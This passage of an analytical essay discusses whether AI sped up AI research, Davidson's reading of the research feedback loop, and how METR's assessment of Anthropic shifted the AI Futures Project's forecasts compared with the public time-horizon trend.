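- **From more labour to more research.** Some economists expect the scarcer of labour and computing power to hold research back, in which case extra labour would have made little difference. Anthropic's speed-up rules out the strongest version of this view, because its computing power had not started growing faster. But a shortage could still appear later, and Davidson had always thought that more likely.
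- **From more research back to better models.** Some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from extra effort. This suggests that research pays off slightly better than he had believed.

If AI didn't cause the speed-up, the most likely explanation is that research effort now yields more progress than before. That would support the last step of the argument instead of the first. So anyone who accepts that progress became faster has some reason to think the loop is stronger, whatever they believe about the cause. This reasoning won't persuade people who doubt that progress sped up, and it gives less support if the gain came from a single technique that companies can adopt only once.

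Davidson remains unsure whether an intelligence explosion would happen, and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project seems to be. He adds that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even if it didn't keep accelerating, and he doesn't think the world could cope with that either.

His distinction also applies to METR's public trend. A time horizon that keeps doubling is evidence about when AI might automate research, but it provides almost no information about what happens afterwards, because people did nearly all the research during the years the trend covers.

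### The public trend or the private evidence?

The AI Futures Project's record is the best for comparison because the group has published its reasons each time it changed its forecasts. The forecasts cover different milestones, so only the direction and rough size of each change can be compared.

| When | Main reason for the change | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| After April 2025 | Errors and improvements in the first model | 27 months later |
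| December 2025 | New model, with less help from AI before full automation | 3 to 5 years later |
| April 2026 | Steeper time horizon trend, and the strength of Opus 4.6 | about 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | Speed-up of engineers, and revenue | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | about 3 years earlier for Lifland |

The assessment changed these forecasters' views about twice as much as the public trend did, and in days instead of months. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because they also used other new evidence in November, including Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated. The trend had also been changing their views gradually since 2025, and forecasters who expect a trend to continue have little reason to change their forecasts when it does. There is no comparable record of how the assessment affected people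 outside this group, and little evidence that the trend affected them much.

Forecasters outside METR and Anthropic saw METR's conclusions but only a small part of the private evidence, so they changed their forecasts largely because they trusted METR. It had earned that trust partly through years of public measurements.

The larger change therefore depends on the evidence that outsiders are least able to check. Lifland and colleagues again invited readers to correct mistakes in their November forecast. Readers can check the extrapolations, but they can't check METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.
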